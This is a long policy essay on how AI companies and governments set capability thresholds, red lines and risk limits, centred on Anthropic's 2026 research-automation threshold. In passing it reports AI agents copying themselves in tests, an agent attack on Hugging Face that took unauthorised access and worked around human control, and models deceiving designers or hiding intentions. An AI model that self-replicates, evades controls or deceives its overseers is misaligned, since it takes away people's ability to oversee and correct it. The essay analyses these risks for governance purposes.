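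In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful for how much new and sometimes alarming information Anthropic had volunteered in its August report. He came away moderately reassured, presuming that the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst of it. A company could leave out worse things than the sentence about plausibly exceeding two, but that sentence was the most useful one in the report for anyone who wanted to know whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold.

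Very few people could have noticed. Until July, Anthropic's policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to see the unredacted report. The July revision reduced that to at least 200 employees because, Anthropic said, some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company. METR saw the report because Anthropic had agreed to an unusually open assessment. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the review covered. Agents' task horizons double in roughly that time.

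Anthropic's July revision redefined the threshold only a week before 15 July. The change it explained in detail probably made no difference, though the timing looks suspicious at first. That change excludes cases in which overall progress is steady or slowing, and Anthropic's progress was getting faster.

### The November declaration

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its most important statements about the threshold appeared in its filings for investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the same passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment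 on its overall pace and the future models it expected, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Others had reached the same conclusion a few days earlier. METR's assessment of 5 November found that Anthropic was probably progressing about twice as fast as before. The next day Cotra, giving her personal view, said she thought the company had already crossed its threshold.

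On 9 November, however, Anthropic had published the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, said that Anthropic didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Within two days, Anthropic had therefore told customers that its newest model was below the threshold and told investors that the company was above it.

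Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. That is correct, but this distinction also shows what is wrong with the threshold. Karnofsky's formula begins "if an AI model has capability X", so people can identify the model and decide what to do with it. Anthropic's threshold had come to describe the company instead of a model, and system cards are a poor source of information about a company.

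Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's expectation was reasonable. The filing doesn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models, along with other evidence, from METR's assessment, and METR says readers have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

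### What the declaration required

Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The declaration did not lead to a pause, and the policy did not call for one.

The policy does list what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold. It will research ambitious and perhaps unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-equipped attackers. It will keep central records of all important AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI models. It will systematically test its models' goals and tendencies, and improve its own attacks on its safeguards until they reveal more weaknesses than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It will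 also publish reports on this work and submit them to at least one independent reviewer.

These are sensible measures, but most of them did not depend on the threshold. Anthropic had already set the first four as goals in February, when it announced version 3.0. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed one of them on 6 October, more than a month before the declaration and ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027. This was an automated system for attacking its safeguards against biological weapons, which it compared with the results of its reward programmes between April and September. A promise to do something once a threshold is crossed adds nothing if the company would do it anyway.

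External review ought to be the exception, because the policy requires it when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated research. But the November declaration was about expected models and the overall pace, and the system card put the newest released model below the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any model that triggers compulsory review, because the policy defines the threshold by the pace of the whole company but attaches the duties to individual models. Anthropic may well arrange reviews anyway, as it did with METR before it had any obligation to.

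Anthropic also promises to delay development in two circumstances. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. The first condition is hard to meet in a close race. The second would need strong evidence about the safety of every rival, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence even about Anthropic. In other cases, the company says it would strongly consider a pause, which leaves the choice to its executives.

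The industry-wide recommendations for the same threshold are far more demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a user backed by a leading state nor any of its own employees, including the chief executive, could cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its models. It should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence. If Anthropic had promised to meet this standard or stop, the declaration of 10 November would have been one of the most consequential events in the industry's history.

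### Did Anthropic choose a convenient moment?

Critics of the declaration mostly objected to Anthropic's racing, not to the wording of the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, and its chair Max Tegmark condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

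A more specific complaint about thresholds like this is that a company can decide when it has reached them. Anthropic's case offers a fair amount of evidence for this. The company had a stake in the answer, and it wrote the definition and revised it in April and again in July. It also held nearly all the data, chose what to redact, and told the public "less than two" while telling a smaller group that more than two was plausible.

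The actual choice doesn't look very convenient, though. Anthropic declared the threshold met while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which is an odd time to volunteer that its research might be getting out of control. Companies that sell shares do face legal trouble if they hide important risks, and that may have influenced the decision more than the safety policy did. The declaration also obliged the company to do very little. We can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have been as forthcoming if crossing the line had meant stopping its largest training run. A company under that pressure would have a much stronger reason to find that its figure fell just short of the threshold, at 1.97 for example.

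Karnofsky's 2024 paper offers a partial defence of the repeated changes to these thresholds. He argued that companies were not waiting for a thorough analysis before building more powerful models, so they shouldn't wait for one before committing to safeguards. They should make educated guesses about where to put their tripwires and improve them as they learned more. On this view, three years of revisions reflect learning, and replacing the replication threshold with one for research automation was a reasonable response to a better understanding of the threat.

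That defence works for the changes to the "if", but less well for the "then", which became weaker as the models became more capable. In 2023, reaching the autonomy threshold meant stricter safeguards whatever anyone else was doing. In 2026, it meant a list of plans that were mostly under way, and a promise to delay that depends on competitors. Anthropic's reasons for the change may be sound, but they came from learning that the company was in a race, not from a better understanding of AI capabilities.

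### A bad threshold or a bad idea?

Much of what went wrong is specific to this threshold. It is based on a pace of progress, which takes months to measure, and on how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. It also takes account of expectations, and Anthropic keeps the basis for those secret. A threshold for a concrete ability, such as installing a working copy of a model on a computer with a given level of security, would have none of these problems.

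Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons, which describe what a model can help someone do, also proved ambiguous, like those for research automation. The easy tests stopped being informative, and the hard ones took so long that the models were out of date by the time the tests were finished. Any threshold for a complicated ability in a fast-moving field will probably have a wide range around it where experts can't agree whether a model has crossed it.

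How the company acts inside that band matters more than how wide the band is. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons because it could no longer show that they were unnecessary. Nobody had to prove that the model was dangerous, so the commitment worked despite the ambiguity. The July 2026 policy reverses this burden for research automation, where the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. Under the 2024 rule, the company would have had to show that it was far enough from a doubling, which it could not have done with a central estimate just under two. The safeguards would have been due in August whether the true figure was 1.8 or 2.2, so the dispute over 1.97 would not have affected the outcome.

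If every uncertain result triggers expensive safeguards, companies will pay for some they don't need and will look for ways to loosen the rule. The expense is easier to bear if the first safeguards required are mild. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A threshold at 1.5 would be no easier to locate than one at two, but a company that crossed it without noticing would still have some time before reaching two.

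## Can a red line work if nobody knows where the danger begins?

Companies could avoid disputes like the one over 1.97 by choosing limits that are easy to observe, even if nothing dangerous happens exactly at the limit. The best-known limit of this kind separates nuclear weapons from conventional ones.

### Why a small atomic bomb is still nuclear

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't trust or even talk to each other. When he asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't plan it together, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. The station is no better than many other places, but people expect each other to think of it. Economists call such a choice a focal point.

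Limits can be focal points too. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalls that by about 1960 the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons shouldn't apply to these. But even a small nuclear depth charge, used against a submarine far out at sea, would have broken it. One argument for the taboo was that there is "no natural stopping place" between the smallest nuclear weapon and the largest. If an army may use a one-kiloton bomb, it is hard to explain why it may not use a two-kiloton one, so zero is the one limit that enemies can settle on without negotiating.

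Schelling finds the same pattern in the Korean War. The United States did not bomb airbases in China. Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria to attack American targets first landed at North Korean airstrips so that the raids would count as coming from North Korea, even though landing there made no difference to the damage.

A line can therefore hold without any jump in harm, which is the best argument for red lines if the risk is a continuum. But the nuclear taboo had advantages that a limit on AI agents would lack. A nuclear explosion is very hard to hide, while an agent could copy itself without anyone noticing. The taboo also grew stronger as it aged. In 1964, President Johnson could point to "19 peril-filled years" in which no country had used the bomb, and nobody can yet point to a similar record for AI.

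People who dislike a line can also weaken it. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, called the line between nuclear and conventional weapons a "false distinction" and wanted to remove the taboo. Schelling warns that someone with this aim may cross a line when it matters little, so that it no longer holds when it matters a lot. American arms controllers in the 1970s rejected a plan to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground, because they wanted even useful nuclear explosions to remain unthinkable. A ban on unauthorised copying by AI agents would be weaker in this respect, because it would exempt the thousands of authorised copies that companies start every day.

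The history of nuclear restraint is also only one case, and Schelling concedes that it may have been luck. He attributes the restraint between the two superpowers mainly to fear of retaliation. The nuclear taboo better explains restraint in wars such as the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where the other side had no nuclear weapons.

### Rules, standards and two kinds of error

Lawyers have a separate argument for sharp lines. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50, while courts decide what a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" requires afterwards, when they judge a case. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because drivers and courts have to work out what is required every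 time. The case for a rule therefore gets stronger the more often the law applies.

Suppose an agent may run for more than 24 hours only if a person checks its work. This rule would require a check on a harmless agent that spends 30 hours tidying a library catalogue, but not on a dangerous one that has full control of a hospital's network for 20 hours. Danger depends on what an agent can reach as well as how long it runs, so the rule can be wrong even about runs much shorter or longer than 24 hours. If danger depended only on running time, all the errors would involve runs close to 24 hours.

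To put numbers on this, suppose 100 of every 1,000 runs are dangerous. The 24-hour rule catches 80 of them and also requires checks on 70 harmless runs. An unnecessary check costs $1,000, and a dangerous run that nobody checks does $10,000 of harm on average. The alternative is a standard, under which an expert spends $200 judging each run and makes fewer mistakes. A third option is a stricter rule with a limit of 12 hours:

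| | Harmless runs checked | Dangerous runs missed | Cost of errors | Cost of judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour rule | 70 | 20 | $270,000 | $0 | $270,000 |
| Standard | 40 | 10 | $140,000 | $200,000 | $340,000 |
| 12-hour rule | 150 | 10 | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |

The 24-hour rule makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the standard but costs $70 less per run. If the rule costs $700,000 more to write than the standard, it pays for itself after 10,000 runs. The 12-hour rule makes the most mistakes but costs the least, because most of its mistakes are unnecessary checks, and a missed danger costs ten times as much as an unnecessary check. That cost difference and the ease of checking a 12-hour limit make it a good one, even though nothing special happens to an agent after 12 hours.

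A rule also leaves companies less room to argue that they complied. Under a standard, a company that knows far more about its agents than the regulator does can argue afterwards that almost anything it did was reasonable. But a company can still evade a rule, for example by restarting its agent every 23 hours if the limit is 24. Anthropic's threshold of twice the usual pace includes a number, but it works mostly as a standard because applying it takes so much judgment.

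### Ten students and a cliff

The main evidence against relying on an uncertain danger comes from climate change experiments. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each, and give them to the group. Every chip given paid each of the ten players 5 cents. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. The researchers didn't mention the climate.

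When the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight out of ten reached it. In each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. All ten groups reached the threshold when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Players proposed an average of 166 chips for the group, pledged a total of 158, and gave 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other had a 93% chance of it.

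A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), varied the width of the range:

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

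The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so they probably describe the same groups. The new finding is the sharp drop between the second row and the third. The six groups in the second row that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it, while every group in the third row failed.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a break at about this point. An expensive chip costs €1 and pays its buyer 5 cents, so it costs 95 cents net. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w, which is worth €15/w to the buyer. Buying it makes sense for a selfish player only if

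15/w ≥ 0.95

or when the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. For the group, a chip is worth far more, because it protects ten people. Even with a range of 100, it brings the group €2 in expected benefits for a cost of €1. So the group wants its members to give, and each member would rather someone else did.

In the 2012 experiment, when players didn't know the threshold, 36% gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, and 30% gave nothing. When they knew the threshold, 56% gave exactly 15, an equal share of the 150 needed and an obvious focal point. AI companies that don't know where the danger begins may similarly settle on whatever safeguards are easy to adopt, as Anthropic did when it promised measures that were mostly already under way.

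Better warnings might help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a ten-round version in groups of six and could see what the others gave as they played. In some groups, the threshold could at first be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it was between $108 and $132, and they cooperated more, though not reliably. Learning that it was between $84 and $156 didn't help. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. So talk of a dangerous level of AI could encourage some restraint even if nobody can locate that level, but probably not enough.

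### Are AI developers like the students?

The result depends on how much each player stands to lose. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the same formula would allow for a range of up to 158 chips, so selfish players would have reason to cooperate even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Someone who expects a loss of control to kill everyone, including the developers, could therefore argue that the experiments are too pessimistic. But the students all knew that a threshold existed, while AI developers disagree about whether there is one. For a developer who thinks there is only a 10% chance that any threshold exists, the expected loss is 10% of €150, or €15 again.

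Another difference makes cooperation harder. The students' chips added up, so one player could make up for another's shortfall. If any single developer can cause the disaster, nobody can compensate for a careless one. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. But a few companies that deal with each other for years have more ways to reward and punish each other than ten anonymous students in a laboratory.

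The experiments also relied only on fear of the disaster to enforce a limit. People can instead attach a penalty to a red line, and they can know exactly where the penalty applies even if they don't know where the danger begins. If the students had faced a fine of €1 for every chip they failed to give, giving all 20 would have been in each student's own interest, whatever the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement and cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. The experiments are a strong argument against voluntary promises but only a weak one against red lines with penalties, although someone still has to persuade the players to accept those penalties.

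### Behaviours, capabilities and uses

Proposed red lines for AI can limit a system's behaviour (what it does), its capability (what it could do) or its use (what people do with it). Many proposals mix these up, although the type of limit determines what a regulator has to find out.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. The first is that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

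The words "be able to" make this a limit on capability. On a literal reading, agents had probably crossed it by May 2026, when Palisade's tests showed open models copying themselves to other machines. A person had told them to do it, but they were still able to. Since anyone can download these models, no government can now restore the limit. A limit on behaviour would still be intact, because a model would break it only by copying itself without permission.

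The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the call, which more than 300 prominent people signed. It endorses no particular limits but gives examples, sorted into uses and behaviours. The uses include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, which the United States and China have already agreed to rule out. Several of the examples listed as behaviours are really about capabilities, such as a ban on developing systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

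That wording also leaves more room for automated research than the Beijing statement does. Under the Beijing statement, an AI system needs both human approval and human assistance to improve itself, so a company couldn't fully automate its research. The *Global Call* requires only authorisation. A company that tells its agents to build their successors has authorised that work, so it could argue that it hasn't crossed the line.

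By early 2026, the campaign had held six workshops in five countries, and reported that the same six areas of concern came up at each one, including loss of control and cyberattacks. Agreeing on areas is much easier than agreeing on limits. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on one of these workshops, lists seven areas and says that its specific red lines do not represent full consensus. A focal point has to be one particular line that everybody can name, and seven areas could contain dozens of possible lines. The campaign's plan for late 2026 was also more modest than its call, as it hoped for a UN resolution or a joint ministerial statement that would start treaty negotiations.

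Political interest grew during the year. *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification. Later in September, several heads of state called for international control of the most advanced models. The policy director of the Future of Life Institute responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) by repeating another of Türk's demands, that companies limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI) until research has made it safe. He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

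*The MisAnthropic Statement*, the most prominent statement of November 2026, draws no red line. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while presenting itself as a safety company, and says that people must reject its attempt to amass power. Its signatories could hardly have agreed on a limit, since they include both Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who is well known for wanting AI to develop faster. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, goes further and demands that Anthropic stop the drive for self-improvement and support a law that would make its competitors stop too.

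This table sorts the main proposals by what they restrict:

| Proposed limit | Source | What it restricts | Could outsiders observe a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help | IDAIS | Capability | Tests can reveal the ability, unless the model hides it |
| No actions that unduly increase an AI system's power | IDAIS | Behaviour | Only in clear cases, since "unduly" calls for judgment |
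| No substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction | IDAIS | Capability | Tests give ambiguous results |
| No system able to carry out very costly cyberattacks alone | IDAIS | Capability | Tests can reveal the ability |
| No system able to mislead its designers consistently about the other limits | IDAIS | Capability | Hardly ever, since successful deception goes unnoticed |
| No AI authority over nuclear launches | *Global Call* | Use | Only with access to military secrets |
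| No AI that deceives users into thinking it is human | *Global Call* | Use | Yes, users and testers can check |
| No system that people can't immediately shut down | *Global Call* | Capability | Only by trying to shut it down |
| No drive for self-improving AI | Future of Life Institute | Use | Mostly from inside the company |

The last row shows that a red line doesn't always avoid the problem of degree. The Future of Life Institute describes recursive self-improvement as AI that can build itself, and cites Anthropic's disclosure that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. If the red line bans all help from AI, every major developer crossed it years ago. If it bans only AI research done without people, a company could progress several times as fast as today and still comply. Any limit in between needs a number, and choosing it raises the same problems as Anthropic's threshold. Zero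 would be a natural focal point, as it is for nuclear weapons, but companies would have to give up tools that their engineers use all day.

### A ban on unauthorised copying

Copying is easier to forbid than self-improvement because it is a distinct event. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples of red lines on behaviour. Suppose a law makes developers responsible if an agent copies itself to another computer, unless a person approved that particular copy. To enforce it, a regulator needs evidence that the copy exists and that nobody approved it. The regulator doesn't need to know the agent's task horizon or whether danger jumps at some level of autonomy.

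Such a law would also be easy to obey, since few legitimate jobs require an agent to copy itself without telling anyone. The requirement to approve each copy is important because a company could otherwise tell an agent to use whatever computers it needs, then claim to have authorised everything that followed.

The ban's weakness is that a breach provides evidence only after it has happened. In the birth-death model of replication, when the reproduction ratio R is above 1, an escaped copy and all its descendants die out by chance with probability 1/R. If R is 1.1, a single escape dies out 91% of the time and gives people a warning while doing fairly little harm. If R is 2, it dies out half the time, and if R is 10, only one time in ten. Defenders who noticed the first copy could improve these odds by removing copies faster. But several agents may escape at once. About 700 agents took part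 in the attack on Hugging Face, and if that many had each made an independent copy, at least one would almost certainly have founded a lasting population even with R at 1.1.

Punishment is also a poor way to prevent an irreversible disaster. The law can't deter an AI agent that doesn't care about fines, so it has to deter the developer. A developer who expects to survive a breach has reason to fear the penalty, but if the first breach leads to a permanent loss of control, there may be no court left to impose it.

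A ban on copying therefore needs precautions that apply before any agent has broken it. IDAIS would require developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems won't cross the red lines. It would also make access to world markets depend on national rules that meet the common standard, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions. But to decide which agents need strict isolation, someone has to judge which ones could copy themselves, which is again a question about capability. That question is narrower than where danger begins, and erring on the side of caution sacrifices only some convenience. Claude Opus 4.6 did well enough in Palisade's tests that a cautious regulator would have required its isolation without waiting for an agent to escape.

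## What would rules for a continuous risk look like?

A ban on unauthorised copying gives a regulator a single event to look for. Broad permissions, weak supervision and fast research also make agents more dangerous, but by degrees, and no event shows when any of them has gone too far. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have a similar problem, and one of their solutions is to limit the risk itself.

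### Limiting the probability of harm

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast it with a capability threshold, which is only a stand-in for risk. The US aviation authority uses a risk threshold when it wants failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, it expects operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

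Suppose a regulator applied a limit like this to an agent that maintains software for a payments company. The annual chance of an accident costing more than $1 billion must not exceed 1 in 10,000. The agent does 100,000 jobs a year and takes an unauthorised action in one job out of every thousand, so it takes about 100 such actions a year. The risk then depends on what the agent has permission to do:

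| Permission | Chance that one unauthorised action costs $1 billion | Annual risk | Annual risk if the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100 either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose changes for a person to approve | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Change the live system directly | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 |

The same agent is well within the limit with one set of permissions and ten times over it with the other. A capability threshold would treat both cases the same, so someone who holds the continuum view has good reason to prefer a limit on risk.

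The result depends on the estimates in the second column, and billion-dollar accidents are too rare to count. If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100, the range for each row includes the limit, and the company can't show whether either arrangement is safe.

A small chance of a serious oversight can also matter more than the estimate. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its figure of 1 in 100,000 is right. There is a 10% chance that it has missed something, such as a way for the agent to approve its own changes, and that the true risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

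Aircraft engineers also combine the failure rates of parts, which they know from experience, instead of testing a whole aircraft for a billion hours. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But developers of AI agents have few failure rates that stay the same from one model to the next, and their safeguards may not be independent. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent it watches may overlook exactly the mistakes the agent makes.

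Koessler and colleagues therefore don't want risk estimates alone to settle decisions. They also worry that a limit on estimated risk would reward companies for low estimates. They recommend first choosing a tolerable level of risk, then working out which capabilities would exceed it with given safeguards in place, and using those capabilities as the practical triggers. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way, to decide which safety measures are adequate. A capability threshold chosen this way would at least have a reason behind it, unlike a round number such as twice the usual pace of research. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the tolerable risk, because it means weighing harms to the public against benefits and the cost of safeguards.

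A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 shows how much can depend on a rule's wording. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

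The draft gives exact figures for severity but none for probability. The word "imminent" is a particular problem for a continuous risk because a danger that grows slightly every month may never seem imminent until it is too late. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

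### The EU's risk tiers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, roughly follows Koessler and colleagues' recommendation. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each kind of severe risk, including loss of control, a company that signs must define a series of measurable risk tiers. It must base the tiers on capabilities, and may add other measures such as a model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached.

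The company also has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its assessment. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. The code is stricter than most voluntary policies because this duty doesn't depend on what competitors do.

But each company writes its own tiers, so two companies with equally capable models could place them differently. The requirement to define a tier their models haven't reached makes companies think ahead, but a company whose model has reached the top tier can meet the requirement by adding another above it. The AI Act also draws a line, classifying models as posing systemic risk if developers used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train them. Koessler and colleagues consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but a useful first filter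 because companies can measure and forecast it early.

### Risk reports and outside reviewers

A company can also redo its whole safety argument every few months instead of waiting for a model to reach a fixed level. Anthropic has published two risk reports of this kind in 2026. The August report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases much of its argument on probabilities expressed in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have an unnoticed, severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. If they did, it considers its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. How much risk remains depends on what probabilities those words stand for. If the safeguards would work 60% of the time, the chance of a hidden problem that they couldn't contain would be 2% if "very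 unlikely" meant 5%, and 0.4% if it meant 1%. When Anthropic raised its overall rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low" in August, it acknowledged that the same evidence could plausibly support the old rating.

Repeated reports help companies catch their own mistakes. Anthropic also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its filters against dangerous requests had a gap for eleven months. A company that assessed each model only once, before release, would have had fewer opportunities to make such a correction.

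The reports are less useful against abrupt changes. Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. The August report covers February to July, and at the current rate agents' task horizons more than double in that time.

Outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning, but their independence depends on the terms of the review. In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight because they had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions. Readers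 who trust METR have little reason to object to this outcome, but a less scrupulous company could use the same terms to suppress a review it disliked.

The terms had improved by November, when METR published its work on automated research. METR then had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Readers learned from this that most of the best evidence was missing, but they still couldn't see it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also taken part together in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the agents they use internally, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

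Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisors to leave.

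Reviews may soon become more common. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six large companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and the companies will hire the auditors themselves, so Gyges's objection would apply here too.

### Safeguards that follow permissions

Developers can also tie safeguards to what an agent is allowed to do and how much damage it could cause, as Apollo Research suggests. An agent that reads documents might need only a log of its actions. One that proposes changes to software might need a person to approve each change, and one that moves money or alters hospital records might need live monitoring and a tested way to undo its work. With this approach, a company has to judge only what could go wrong in a particular job, not whether the agent is dangerous in general.

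This approach is vulnerable to many small extensions. Suppose a company gives an agent ten new permissions over a year, each raising the risk by 20%. None may look serious enough to refuse, but together they multiply the risk by more than six. Reviewers therefore have to consider all of an agent's permissions every time it gets a new one, and someone has to set a maximum for the total risk.

Safeguards could also tighten when agents start to behave in worrying ways. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to spot an attack before it happens. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they propose watching for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.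 They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and by February 2026 they had found documented examples of all seven indicators.

Because all the indicators have appeared, the warning level depends on where and how often they appear. At level 0 none have appeared, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures don't work.

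The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard these levels are to apply. The agents were in a test, which suggests level 1. But they broke into a real company, and the attack arguably combined three indicators, because the agents obtained access nobody had given them, coordinated in ways that got around human control, and competently pursued a goal nobody intended. Three indicators in one case suggest level 4. If a government had promised emergency measures at level 4, officials would have had to decide which level applied during the emergency, delaying their response. They could avoid some of that delay by deciding in advance how to classify a range of hypothetical incidents.

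Warning levels are also little help against a treacherous turn, because an agent that hides its intentions well produces few indicators.

### A speed limit

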